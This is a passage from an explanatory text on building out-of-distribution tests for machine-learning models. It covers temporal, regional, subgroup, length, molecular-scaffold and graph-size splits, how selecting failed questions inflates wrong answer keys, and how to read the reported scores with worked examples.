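3. Order or group the samples by that attribute. The images go in order of year, and into five regions.
4. Choose the cut. Images from before 2013 are for training and those from 2016 onwards for testing. The years between are for choosing the model's settings.
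5. Train a second model on a set of the same size that lacks the difference, and compare the scores.

A model trained only on the old images was right 32.3% of the time on new images from its worst region. Replacing some of the old training images with new ones raised this worst-region accuracy to 48.6%. The difference of 16.3 points is an estimate of how much accuracy is lost by training only on old images.

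For step 5, testers often use a random split, shuffling all the samples and dividing them into training and test sets of the same sizes as before. Koh and colleagues point out that this doesn't control for the difficulty of the test samples. One of their datasets, for the task of finding heads of wheat, uses fields in Europe for training and fields in North America for testing. Heads are harder to find where they grow close together, so one continent's fields may be harder than the other's for any model.

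Let A(P, Q) be the accuracy of a model trained on samples from P and tested on samples from Q, with P for Europe and Q for North America. The fall in accuracy from one continent to the other has two parts:

$$A(P,P)-A(P,Q) = \big[A(P,P)-A(Q,Q)\big] + \big[A(Q,Q)-A(P,Q)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the accuracy lost by training on the wrong continent. If A(P,P) = 75%, A(Q,Q) = 65% and A(P,Q) = 50%, accuracy would fall by 25 points, but training on the wrong continent would account for only 15 of them.

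Measuring A(Q,Q) properly requires as many labelled North American images as European ones, and testers rarely have that many. Koh and colleagues therefore added some of the available images from the test continent to the training set and tested on the rest, as they did with the satellite images. Accuracy on the wheat data was 63.3% with the mixed training set and 49.6% with European images only. The mixed model has to fit both continents, so this comparison may slightly understate how much accuracy the change of continent loses.

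### Testing a model and testing a learning method

A tester who selects only the test cases can run them on any finished model, and the score describes that model. If the tester also selects the training data, they have to train a new model, and the score describes the learning method (the architecture and training procedure together) applied to a certain kind of data.

Experiments in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) started from a copy of SmolLM3, an open language model with three billion parameters, saved partway through training. By then, the model had learned from texts of up to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and using information in long inputs, this copy scored 83.5 at 4,000 tokens and 0.1 at 8,000.

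They then trained several versions of the copy further, all on texts of the original length. With the usual settings, the score at 8,000 tokens was 1.1. Using dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the network's internal values during training, raised that score to 50.6 but lowered the score at 4,000 tokens to 74.1. Since both versions were trained on texts of the same length, the improvement came from the training procedure.

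The finished SmolLM3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens after that early copy, including much longer texts. The same 8,000-token input is therefore an unfamiliar length for the early copy but not for the finished model. On a task where the model learns from examples in its input, the finished model scored 78.2 at 64,000 tokens and 4.6 at 128,000.

Outsiders can't test the learning method behind a large commercial model in this way. Developers seldom publish the training data, so a tester doesn't know which lengths, topics or sources were missing from it. Even a tester who knew everything in the data would still have to leave out the selected samples and retrain the whole model. Further training on a chosen dataset doesn't help, because it cannot remove what the model learned earlier.

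Researchers can train small models of the same type instead, but the results may not carry over. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tried both designs on the same tasks in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They also gave five finished language models a description of each task, three solved examples and a new input, with sizes up to 128.

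Because some tasks are easier to guess than others, they rescaled accuracy a by the accuracy b of guessing:

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

A model that is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no task, where b is 50%, scores 90%, which was the threshold for counting a task as solved.

| Task | Small transformers, beyond their training sizes | Best finished language model |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a 1 anywhere in the list? | Solved | Solved |
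| Are most of the entries 1? | Solved | Not solved |
| Does the graph have an edge between these two nodes? | Not solved | Solved |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Not solved | Not solved |

The designs give opposite results in the two middle rows, so a tester who inferred the abilities of language models from small transformers would be wrong in both cases. The finished models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so the last column probably understates what they can do in ordinary use.

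The small transformers' successes show that training can find a solution, but not that it usually will. For each task, Altabaa and colleagues trained 135 models, covering three model sizes and nine ways of representing position with five random starts each, and counted the task as solved if at least one passed. The failure on odd numbers of 1s has little to do with length, because the transformers could not fit their training data. Without a score at the training sizes, it would have looked like a failure to generalise.

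### Subgroups

A tester can group samples by an attribute that should not affect the answer. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour and gender. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained a network on it to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well by treating signs of masculinity as evidence of dark hair.

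The usual score for such a test is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst:

$$WGA(f)=\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where $D_g$ contains the test samples from group g. The network was 94.8% accurate on average and 41.1% accurate in its worst group. Since blond men make up less than 1% of the data, it could have misclassified every one of them and lost less than a point of average accuracy. It had classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group, so it had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

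Sagawa and colleagues found a smaller gap in a language task, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the researchers grouped the sentence pairs by correct answer and by whether they contained such a word. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. Roth and colleagues treat worst-group accuracy as a more detailed look at the task metric. It is also a selection test, because the tester selects unaltered samples that could expose a particular shortcut.

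The same groups can also be used to test finished models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public image-text matching models on CelebA's four groups. Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean the same order on both). But when models differed only in size, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 0.6 points lower in worst-group accuracy, so choosing a larger model is a poor way to improve accuracy on the rare group.

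Two other popular datasets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars, rely only partly on selection. Their images show birds or cars cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, so a model may also react to the pasting.

Worst-group accuracy is noisy because the worst group is often small. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so the 41.1% figure has a sampling error of about seven points either way. Taking the minimum also biases the score downwards. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in each of four groups of 180 people, chance differences between the groups would bring its measured worst-group accuracy down to about 87.7% on average.

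Training choices can affect worst-group accuracy far more than this. In the experiments that *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) kept for analysis, all on Waterbirds or CelebA, standard training produced worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84%. A group's accuracy can also obscure differences within the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group, for example which bird species it contained. One method with slightly better worst-group accuracy on the original data then lost about 34.7%.

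### Source and date

Datasets often record where each sample came from. For another of the WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues divided images of lymph-node tissue by hospital. A model trained to detect tumours was 93.2% accurate on new images from the hospitals in its training set but 70.3% accurate on images from a different hospital. Earlier research suggests that differences in how hospitals stain their slides are the main cause of the drop. The 70.3% figure comes from a single hospital and had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs, so it is a rough guide to accuracy at other hospitals.

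WILDS includes only datasets where performance dropped substantially when the source of the data changed. Koh and colleagues also examined driving scenes from different places and reviews from different years, but left them out after finding no appreciable drop. The collection is useful for developing better methods, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a change of source does harm, and its average drop in performance overstates the effect of an ordinary change of source.

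Dates are especially useful for testing large language models, because a tester who doesn't know what is in the training data may still know when it ends, and can select questions published later. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) did this with programming problems. DeepSeek's coding models did far worse on problems that the website LeetCode had published since September 2023 than on older ones, whereas the scores of OpenAI's GPT models were fairly stable from month to month. Leaked solutions to the older problems are a more likely explanation than harder new problems, which should have lowered the GPT models' scores too.

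If a question was published after a model's training data was collected, its text is new to the model, but the model can still do well by recalling a similar older problem. Developers of the next model may also train on the same questions, so LiveCodeBench keeps adding new ones.

### Length and composition

Lake and Baroni created the best-known selection test for sequences in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions that carry them out, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time, on different selections from these commands.

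| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The rest | 99.8% |
| Those with up to 22 actions | Those with 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" by itself, and all commands without "jump" | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |
| All except combinations with "turn left" | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |

The last two rows apply the same rule to different words, with very different results. The action for "turn left" also appears in the training data as part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks were often trained to produce it in combination with other actions. The action for "jump" appears only by itself. A composition split can therefore be much easier than it looks if the training data contains combinations similar to the missing one.

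In 2022, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported at least 99% accuracy on SCAN, including the split by length, with 14 examples in the prompt. The prompt showed the model how to break a command into parts and solve them in order. But the model had already been trained on a huge, unknown dataset, so the split no longer determined which commands, lengths or similar tasks it had seen. The result shows that the model could do the task, but not whether its learning method generalises from short sequences to long ones.

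Researchers still train transformers on controlled lengths to study that question. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), the main task is adding two binary numbers, as in 1011 + 0110 = 10001. The training numbers have fewer than 20 digits, and the test numbers have 20 to 60. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

Under this rule, small errors add up, as they do in tasks with many steps. If a model got each digit right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, it would get 90% of 21-digit sums fully right but only 74% of 61-digit sums. A tester can separate this effect from a real failure by also reporting accuracy per digit.

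Many failures are too large for that explanation. In one group of results from *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), models trained only on final answers scored at most 0.04 at twice the longest training length, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Where the cut is placed also affects the result. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) discusses the search for a training length N long enough to guarantee correct answers on all longer inputs. If a task has such an N, a method that fails with a cut below N could pass with one above it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) derives guarantees in which making the training examples longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. A single cut can therefore make a method look unable to generalize to longer inputs when slightly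 longer training examples would have been enough, so it is better to test several cuts.

### Molecular scaffolds

Chemists look for useful molecules among structures that nobody has tested yet. A random split simulates this search poorly, because laboratories make molecules in families, and close relatives of most test molecules end up in the training set. A scaffold split keeps families together by putting all molecules with the same scaffold into the same set. To find a molecule's scaffold, software strips off the side chains, leaving the rings and the links between them. Usually the common scaffolds go into the training set and the rare ones into the test set.

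Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, compared random and scaffold splits for ten methods on BACE, a dataset of molecules that may block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. The scores are AUCs, in per cent: the chance that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 50. Five of the methods show the pattern:

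| Method | Random split | Scaffold split | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGRL, pretrained on unlabelled graphs | 85.3 | 61.7 | 23.6 |
| OFA, a general-purpose graph model | 84.0 | 66.6 | 17.3 |
| LLaGA, which connects graphs to a language model | 79.0 | 56.0 | 23.0 |
| GraphSAGE, an ordinary message-passing network | 66.7 | 56.9 | 9.7 |
| GAT, another message-passing network | 62.9 | 48.1 | 14.7 |

BGRL scored best of the ten methods on the random split but came third on the scaffold split, behind OFA and one other method. A chemist who relied on the random split would have picked the wrong method for new structures.

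The size of the drop in score can also mislead. GraphSAGE's score dropped the least of the ten methods, but on new scaffolds it was almost five points below BGRL's. GraphSAGE started near 50, so its score could not drop far before reaching chance level. The score on the scaffold split is therefore more useful than the size of the drop for choosing a method.

On Tox21, a toxicity dataset, the same ten methods lost only 5.4 to 7.5 points. The effect of an unfamiliar scaffold evidently depends on what the model has to predict. Rare scaffolds may also be harder to predict for reasons other than their absence from training, and a comparison with a random split cannot rule that out.

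### Selecting what a model got wrong

A tester can also keep whatever examples an existing model gets wrong, without searching for an attribute. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected photographs of ordinary objects from the web, discarded those that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly, and checked the rest by hand. The resulting set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs. A different network, not used in the selection, classified only about 2% of them correctly, so many of the mistakes were common to networks of that generation.

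Later models that were trained differently did much better. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it compared the model with ResNet-101, a larger relative of the network used to create ImageNet-A. Both were right on 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 77.1% and ResNet-101 scored 2.7%. CLIP also led on a set of sketches, by 60.2% to 25.2%, so it was more robust. But its lead on ImageNet-A was about twice as large, as one would expect if the selection worked against ResNet-101 in particular.

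In safety engineering, tests are meant to find failures. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose collecting data for conditions that a test set lacks, such as unusual combinations of weather and lighting, and treating additions as valuable if they lower measured performance. They tried this on a stop-sign recogniser and a system that finds railway tracks in images, and the enlarged test sets exposed more errors in both. This helps engineers find faults to repair, but the error rate on such a set does not estimate the error rate in real use.

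Suppose a pool has 10,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 200 of them. Model A attempts every question once, and the tester keeps the questions where its answer doesn't match the key.

| Questions | Number in the pool | Model A's chance of a mark | Kept after one attempt | Marked right on a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for A | 9,000 | 98% | 180 | 176 |
| Hard for A | 800 | 25% | 600 | 150 |
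| Wrong key | 200 | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90.2% | 980 | 326 |

Model A scores zero on the 980 questions because they were selected from those it got wrong. On a second attempt it answers 326 of them correctly, or 33%, although the model hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because some of the original failures were bad luck. A developer who updated the model between the two attempts could easily mistake the rise for progress.

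The share of questions with a wrong answer key has risen from 2% to 20%, so a model that answers truthfully can score at most 80% on the new set.

Suppose a model B is exactly as good as A on the whole pool, but has its own 800 hard questions, unrelated to A's. It would get about 92% of the correctly keyed questions right, and so score 73% on the selected set. A tester who didn't know how the set was selected would conclude that B was far better than A. Real models share many weaknesses, so the difference would usually be smaller.

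Repeating the attempts before selecting solves only part of the problem. If the tester keeps a question only when A fails it four times out of four, almost none of the easy questions remain, but about 253 of the hard ones do, along with all 200 questions with wrong answer keys. Those 200 then make up 44% of the set. The rule for Humanity's First Exam, which required only one miss in four attempts, lets in more questions missed by chance. A tester can avoid the false rise by choosing the questions on one set of runs and scoring the model on another, but only checking the answers removes the wrong keys.

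Popular datasets can contain many more errors than the 2% in this example. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet had the wrong label. In the class "centipede" the figure was 60%, mostly because the pictures showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. A classifier that recognised the animals correctly would be marked wrong on those images, so a tester who selected the images it failed on would keep them as test cases.

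### Selecting for cleaner questions

Something similar seems to have happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of expert knowledge whose makers accepted questions only if leading models had failed them. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The filter favoured questions with wrong official answers, and the experts who reviewed the questions missed some of these errors.

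The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) uses in its *Intelligence Index v5*. Cleaning of this kind removes faulty questions so that the test measures the same knowledge more accurately. Other kinds of selection, such as a scaffold split or a set of blond men, pick out samples that bear on a particular property, and would be useful even if every label in the original dataset were correct.

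Cleaning a test set changes scores even when the model stays the same. If the tester in the example deleted the 200 questions with wrong keys, model A's second score would rise from 33% to 42%, so results from before and after a clean-up are not comparable. Reviewers who delete a question whenever several strong models disagree with its key will remove many errors, but they may also remove sound questions that all the models get wrong, which a hard exam most needs. They can reduce that risk by judging each answer without seeing the models' responses.

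## Training on small graphs and testing on large ones

In the eight-graph example, the ring of nine nodes exposed a model whose rule worked only on small rings. A size split tests for the same fault using a real collection of graphs, by putting the smallest in the training set and the largest in the test set.

### Why train on small graphs

Large graphs are often hard to label. For example, one common task is to find the size of the largest group of nodes that are all neighbours of one another, and the only way to get the correct label is to solve the problem. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that this can take a great deal of computation on a large graph, and that people also struggle to label large networks by hand. Training on large graphs takes more resources too. A model that learned from small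 graphs and still worked on large ones would avoid both problems.

The time needed to compute a label can depend more on other features of a problem than on its number of nodes. In *Going with the Flow*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) trained GNNs to estimate how much each agent contributes to the flow through a network when different agents control different links. An exact answer requires the maximum flow for every possible group of agents, and m agents can form $2^m$ groups. Going from 5 agents to 20 therefore multiplies the number of flow computations by 32,768. Going from 20 nodes to 100 raises the usual upper limit on the time for one flow computation about 625-fold, if the links stay equally dense. For 20 agents, they estimated the labels from 10,000 random groups. A tester interested in cases whose labels take long to compute would do better to split this dataset by number of agents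 than by number of nodes.

The test itself also needs labels for large graphs. Testers get them from collections in which somebody has already labelled graphs of every size.

### The standard split

Yehudai and colleagues used the following procedure on seven datasets, and Buffelli and colleagues later used it on five of them.

1. Order the graphs by number of nodes.
2. Put those up to the 50th percentile in the training set.
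3. Set aside a random 10% of these small graphs as validation data, which determine when training stops.
4. Put the graphs from the 90th percentile upwards in the test set.
5. Leave out the graphs in between.

Four of the datasets are now standard for this test. NCI1 and NCI109 contain molecules, and the task is to predict whether each one acts against certain cancer cells. PROTEINS and DD contain proteins, and the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins. A node is a segment of the folded chain in PROTEINS but a single amino acid in DD, so the DD graphs are much larger.

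| Dataset | Small graphs | Average nodes | Large graphs | Average nodes | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 2,157 | 20 | 412 | 61 | 3 |
| NCI109 | 2,079 | 20 | 421 | 61 | 3 |
| PROTEINS | 567 | 15 | 112 | 138 | 9 |
| DD | 592 | 144 | 118 | 746 | 5 |

The same percentiles produce a threefold increase in size from training to test graphs on one dataset and a ninefold increase on another. "Small" is also relative, since the small graphs in DD have more nodes on average than the large graphs in the other three datasets.

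Taking the validation data from the small graphs keeps all information about large graphs out of training. However, a developer then cannot tell from the validation score that a model works only at small sizes.

Yehudai and colleagues found that an ordinary GNN was 7.3 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate on large graphs than on small ones in five of the seven datasets. The drop was larger when the size gap was wider, with the smallest 30% of graphs used for training and the largest 5% for testing. But on PROTEINS and DD, accuracy was slightly higher on the large graphs. The proportions of the two classes change with graph size in these datasets, so plain accuracy can be misleading.

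### The Matthews correlation coefficient

About 90% of the large graphs in PROTEINS belong to one class, so a program that always named that class would be 90% accurate. Yehudai's GNN was 76.0% accurate. Buffelli and colleagues therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which gives no credit for always naming the common class. With one class called positive and the other negative, it is

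$$MCC = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP and TN count the positive and negative graphs that the model classifies correctly. FP counts negative graphs classified as positive, and FN counts positive graphs classified as negative. A perfect model scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a model that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose a test set has 90 positive graphs and 10 negative ones. A model that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate. Both the top and the bottom of the formula are then zero, and by convention its MCC is 0. A second model gets 72 of the positive graphs and 8 of the negative ones right. It is only 80% accurate, but its MCC is

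$$\frac{72\times 8 - 2\times 18}{\sqrt{74\times 90\times 10\times 26}} \approx 0.41$$

The MCC still depends on the class proportions. If the two classes were equally common, a model that got 80% of each right would score 0.60. A difference in MCC between two test sets can therefore come from their class proportions alone.

### Imitating a change of size during training

Buffelli and colleagues used the size split to test a training method that needs no large graphs. The method first makes a smaller copy of each training graph, a process called coarsening. An algorithm sorts the nodes into groups and turns each group into one node. Two new nodes are neighbours if a node in one group was a neighbour of a node in the other. Each new node gets the sum, average or maximum of its members' numbers. At a ratio of 0.8, a chain of ten nodes might become a chain of eight by merging two pairs of neighbours.

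The network processes both versions, and training penalises it if the final numbers at the nodes are distributed differently in the two. If L is the ordinary loss, f(G) the collection of final node values for graph G, and $G_r$ the copy at ratio r, training minimises

$$L + \lambda \sum_{G}\sum_{r} \text{CMD}\big(f(G),\, f(G_r)\big)$$

CMD, the central moment discrepancy, compares two distributions p and q of values between a and b:

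$$\text{CMD}(p,q) = \frac{\|E(p)-E(q)\|_2}{|b-a|} + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\frac{\|c_k(p)-c_k(q)\|_2}{|b-a|^k}$$

The first term compares the averages, and the second compares the spreads and other features of shape. Here $c_k$ is the average of the k-th power of the difference from the mean. For example, suppose the final values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in a graph and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in its copy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages are equal, but the variances are 0.050 and 0.027, and the discrepancy is about 0.026.

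The method works with any GNN. Each round of training takes about 50% longer, but the finished model runs as fast as one trained without the method. Buffelli and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 and the ratios 0.8 and 0.9 using one network's validation results on PROTEINS, and kept these settings for every network and dataset.

These ratios simulate only a small change in graph size. A training graph of 20 nodes has copies of 16 and 18 nodes, while the large graphs in NCI1 average 61. Stronger coarsening did not help. The network GIN scored 0.19 on NCI1 without the method and 0.23 with it, but only 0.07 when the copies had half as many nodes as the originals. Buffelli and colleagues suggest that a small graph loses its useful information when it shrinks that far.

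### What the gains amount to

The table gives average MCCs on the large graphs, without and with the method, for three GNNs that combine neighbours' numbers in different ways.

| Dataset | GCN | GIN | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 0.17 → 0.25 | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| NCI109 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| PROTEINS | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.33 |
| DD | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.23 → 0.27 |
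| Average relative gain | 30% | 21% | 22% |

The headline gains of 21% to 30% are relative to low starting scores. On NCI1, GCN's score rose from 0.17 to 0.25, a relative gain of 47%. Its relative gains on the other three datasets were 27%, 38% and 8%, which brings the average across all four to 30%. In absolute terms, each network gained about 0.05 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model that was equally accurate on both classes would need to classify about 61% of the large NCI1 graphs correctly to score 0.17, and about 66% to score 0.25.

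Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting values. GCN's scores on NCI1 had a standard deviation of 0.06 both with and without the method. Because of this variation, Buffelli and colleagues averaged 50 runs instead of the ten used in earlier work, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.01. GCN's gain on NCI1 is therefore too large to be due to chance in the starting values, but PNA's gain of 0.01 on NCI109 could easily be. A developer who trained GCN on NCI1 once with the method and once without it would have about a five in six chance of getting a higher score with the method.

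More runs do not make up for a small test set. The largest absolute gains were on PROTEINS, whose test set has 112 graphs, only 11 of them in the rarer class. Replacing a few of these proteins with others could change the scores considerably.

An older technique, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, compares graphs by counting the neighbourhood patterns they share. It scored 0.39 on NCI1, far above every GNN in the comparison, but 0.00 on PROTEINS and DD. The new method did best on the other three datasets. On social networks from the music service Deezer, the new method raised scores from 0.49–0.59 to 0.59–0.64.

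Buffelli and colleagues say the method assumes that whatever determines a graph's label does not depend on the graph's size. They recommend adding larger graphs to the training set if small graphs lack the information needed for large ones. They also expect smaller gains when test graphs are much more than nine times as large as training graphs.

Labelling a few large graphs for training can be enough to improve accuracy. In experiments by Yehudai and colleagues, accuracy rose steadily as they added between one and ten labelled large graphs. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) reports that adding 1% to 5% of larger synthetic graphs consistently reduced test error when training and test sizes differed greatly. But moving too much of a fixed training budget to large graphs made the error rise again, apparently because the model saw too few small ones.

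### Size splits in the GOOD benchmark

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) built *GOOD*, a collection of graph tests that includes several size splits. For real data, they sorted existing graphs by size and cut the list into sections. For GOOD-Motif, they generated graphs that each join a base, such as a ladder or a wheel, to one of three small shapes, which the model has to name. A larger base makes the graph larger without changing the correct answer.

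The direction of the size split varies by dataset. According to the node counts in *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), GOOD-Motif has 6 to 45 nodes in training graphs and 68 to 155 in test graphs. GOOD-HIV, where the task is to predict whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating, has 17 to 222 atoms in training molecules and 2 to 14 in test molecules. Its score therefore measures how well a model handles molecules smaller than any it trained on, and is not evidence that the model can handle larger ones.

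Ordinary training did badly in both directions. On GOOD-Motif, accuracy fell from 92.3% at the training sizes to 51.7% on the larger graphs, where guessing would give about 33%. On GOOD-HIV, the AUC fell from 83.7 to 59.9, where guessing gives 50. Gui and colleagues also tried seven training methods for distribution shifts on these two splits. The best of them beat ordinary training by less than one point on each split.

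Unlike the standard protocol, GOOD provides validation graphs with sizes not seen in training. Choosing the final model with these graphs, instead of with graphs at the training sizes, raised the GOOD-HIV score from 58.4 to 59.9. Scores from models chosen in these two ways are not strictly comparable.

### Graph transformers

In message passing, information from distant parts of the graph reaches a node only after many rounds. A graph transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each node receive information from all the others at once. Niv and Rabin (2025), in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, compared three networks on GOOD: vGIN, which uses message passing, a network that uses only attention, and GPS, which combines the two. The table gives their accuracy after ordinary training.

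| Network | GOOD-Motif, training sizes | GOOD-Motif, larger graphs | GOOD-SST2, training lengths | GOOD-SST2, longer sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vGIN | 90.9% | 37.2% | 89.8% | 69.6% |
| Attention only | 93.0% | 88.3% | 86.2% | 78.2% |
| GPS | 93.0% | 84.2% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

GOOD-SST2 represents each sentence as a tree of words, and the task is to classify the sentence as positive or negative. On GOOD-Motif, the three networks are nearly equal at the training sizes and about 50 points apart on larger graphs. Special training methods raised vGIN to at most 54.2%, so the choice of network mattered much more than the training method.

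Attention may not fully explain the transformers' results. Niv and Rabin also gave the two transformers, for each node, the probability that a walk starting there and moving to a random neighbour at each step is back after a given number of steps. Attention itself does not use edges, so the attention-only network must have got its information about them from these probabilities. For short walks, they depend on nearby edges, such as those in the small shapes the model has to identify, and change little when the rest of the graph grows. A fairer test of attention would be to give vGIN the same probabilities.

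The baseline scores were also lower than in the original benchmark. Gui and colleagues had reported 51.3% for a similar network on GOOD-Motif and 77.8% for vGIN on GOOD-SST2, also choosing final models by their scores on graphs of the training sizes. The transformers still score more than 30 points higher than those figures on GOOD-Motif, but GPS scores only three points higher on GOOD-SST2.

### Graphs as pictures

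People can often recognise the overall shape of a network in a drawing, however many nodes it has. In *The Underappreciated Power of Vision Models for Graph Structural Understanding*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2025) drew graphs with standard layout software, trained image classifiers on the drawings, and compared the classifiers with GNNs on four tasks. The training graphs had 20 to 50 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 150.

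In one task, the model must identify which of six kinds of structure a graph has, such as a ring or a set of communities. The table gives accuracy for five of the models. Both image classifiers used the same layout at every graph size.

| Model | 20–50 nodes | 40–100 nodes | 60–150 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, with node degrees only | 80.7% | 54.7% | 33.7% |
| GIN, with node degrees only | 79.9% | 62.5% | 39.3% |
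| GAT, with positional encodings | 94.0% | 96.5% | 85.3% |
| ViT, on drawings | 94.0% | 95.2% | 79.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2, on drawings | 95.2% | 97.2% | 90.3% |

Positional encodings are numbers that describe a node's place in the whole graph, and software computes them before the network runs. With good encodings, a message-passing network came within about five points of the best image classifier on the largest graphs, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. Layout software also uses the whole graph to produce the drawing that the image classifier sees, so both successful approaches start with information that plain message passing has to build up step by step.

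The paper's main results use whichever layout scored best at each size, which makes some classifiers look steadier than they were. They show ViT falling from 94.0% to 86.4%, but the two figures come from different layouts. With a single layout, ViT fell to 79.5%.

On the other tasks, the advantage of drawings was less consistent:

- In deciding whether a graph is symmetric, image classifiers scored 84% to 86% on the largest graphs, and the best GNN scored 69%. But no GNN had scored above 73% at the training sizes, so most of the gap was there before the size changed.
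- In estimating a measure of how well connected a graph is, the best GNN had a smaller error on the largest graphs than the best image classifier (0.052 against 0.095).
- In counting the edges whose removal would split the graph, the best models of each kind were nearly level, with errors of 3.7 for drawings and 3.8 for GNNs.

The image classifiers also needed about ten times as much computing time as GNNs with positional encodings.

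### Selected and generated graphs

Some of these tests select existing graphs. The others generate graphs by rule, which makes them "patterns" in the classification by Roth and colleagues.

| Test | Source of the graphs | Training sizes | Test sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split | Selected from existing collections | Smallest 50% | Largest 10% |
| GOOD-HIV | Selected from existing molecules | 17–222 atoms | 2–14 atoms |
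| GOOD-SST2 | Selected from existing sentences, converted to trees | Short sentences | Longer sentences |
| GOOD-Motif | Generated | 6–45 nodes | 68–155 nodes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Generated, partly from pieces of real graphs | 20–50 nodes | Up to 150 nodes |

A generator can supply graphs of any size with known answers, so generated tests can cover much larger changes in size than tests selected from an existing collection. The tester can also keep other properties fixed as the size grows, whereas in an existing collection any property that varies with size changes too. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained models of processes such as the spread of a disease on graphs of 64 nodes and tested them on up to 8,192. The models could work at the larger sizes when nodes had fairly similar numbers of neighbours, but did poorly when these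 numbers varied widely. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026), the error of specially designed networks did not rise between 64 and 1,024 nodes, while a standard message-passing network failed on the test graphs altogether.

How well a network performs on larger graphs depends as much on the task as on the size of the graphs. *GraphUniverse* (2025) trained networks on generated graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. When the task was to assign each node to a community, which depends mostly on nearby nodes, performance fell by only about 2%. When the task was to count the triangles in the whole graph, GPS networks kept their performance, but GIN networks, which had done well at the training sizes, failed on larger graphs.

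When test graphs differ in size from training graphs, the largest leads for transformers and image classifiers all come from generated graphs. Zhao and colleagues tested image classifiers on NCI1 and PROTEINS, but without a size split. Niv and Rabin did not use the size splits for molecules. Their only size test on existing data was GOOD-SST2, where GPS scored three points above the original benchmark's message-passing score.

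## Why models fail on larger graphs, and what else the size split changes

Large graphs in a real collection usually differ from small ones in more than their number of nodes. Their nodes may have more neighbours, their rings may be longer, and a different class may be the most common. Any of these differences can lower a model's accuracy on a size split, and some can raise it.

### The patterns around a node

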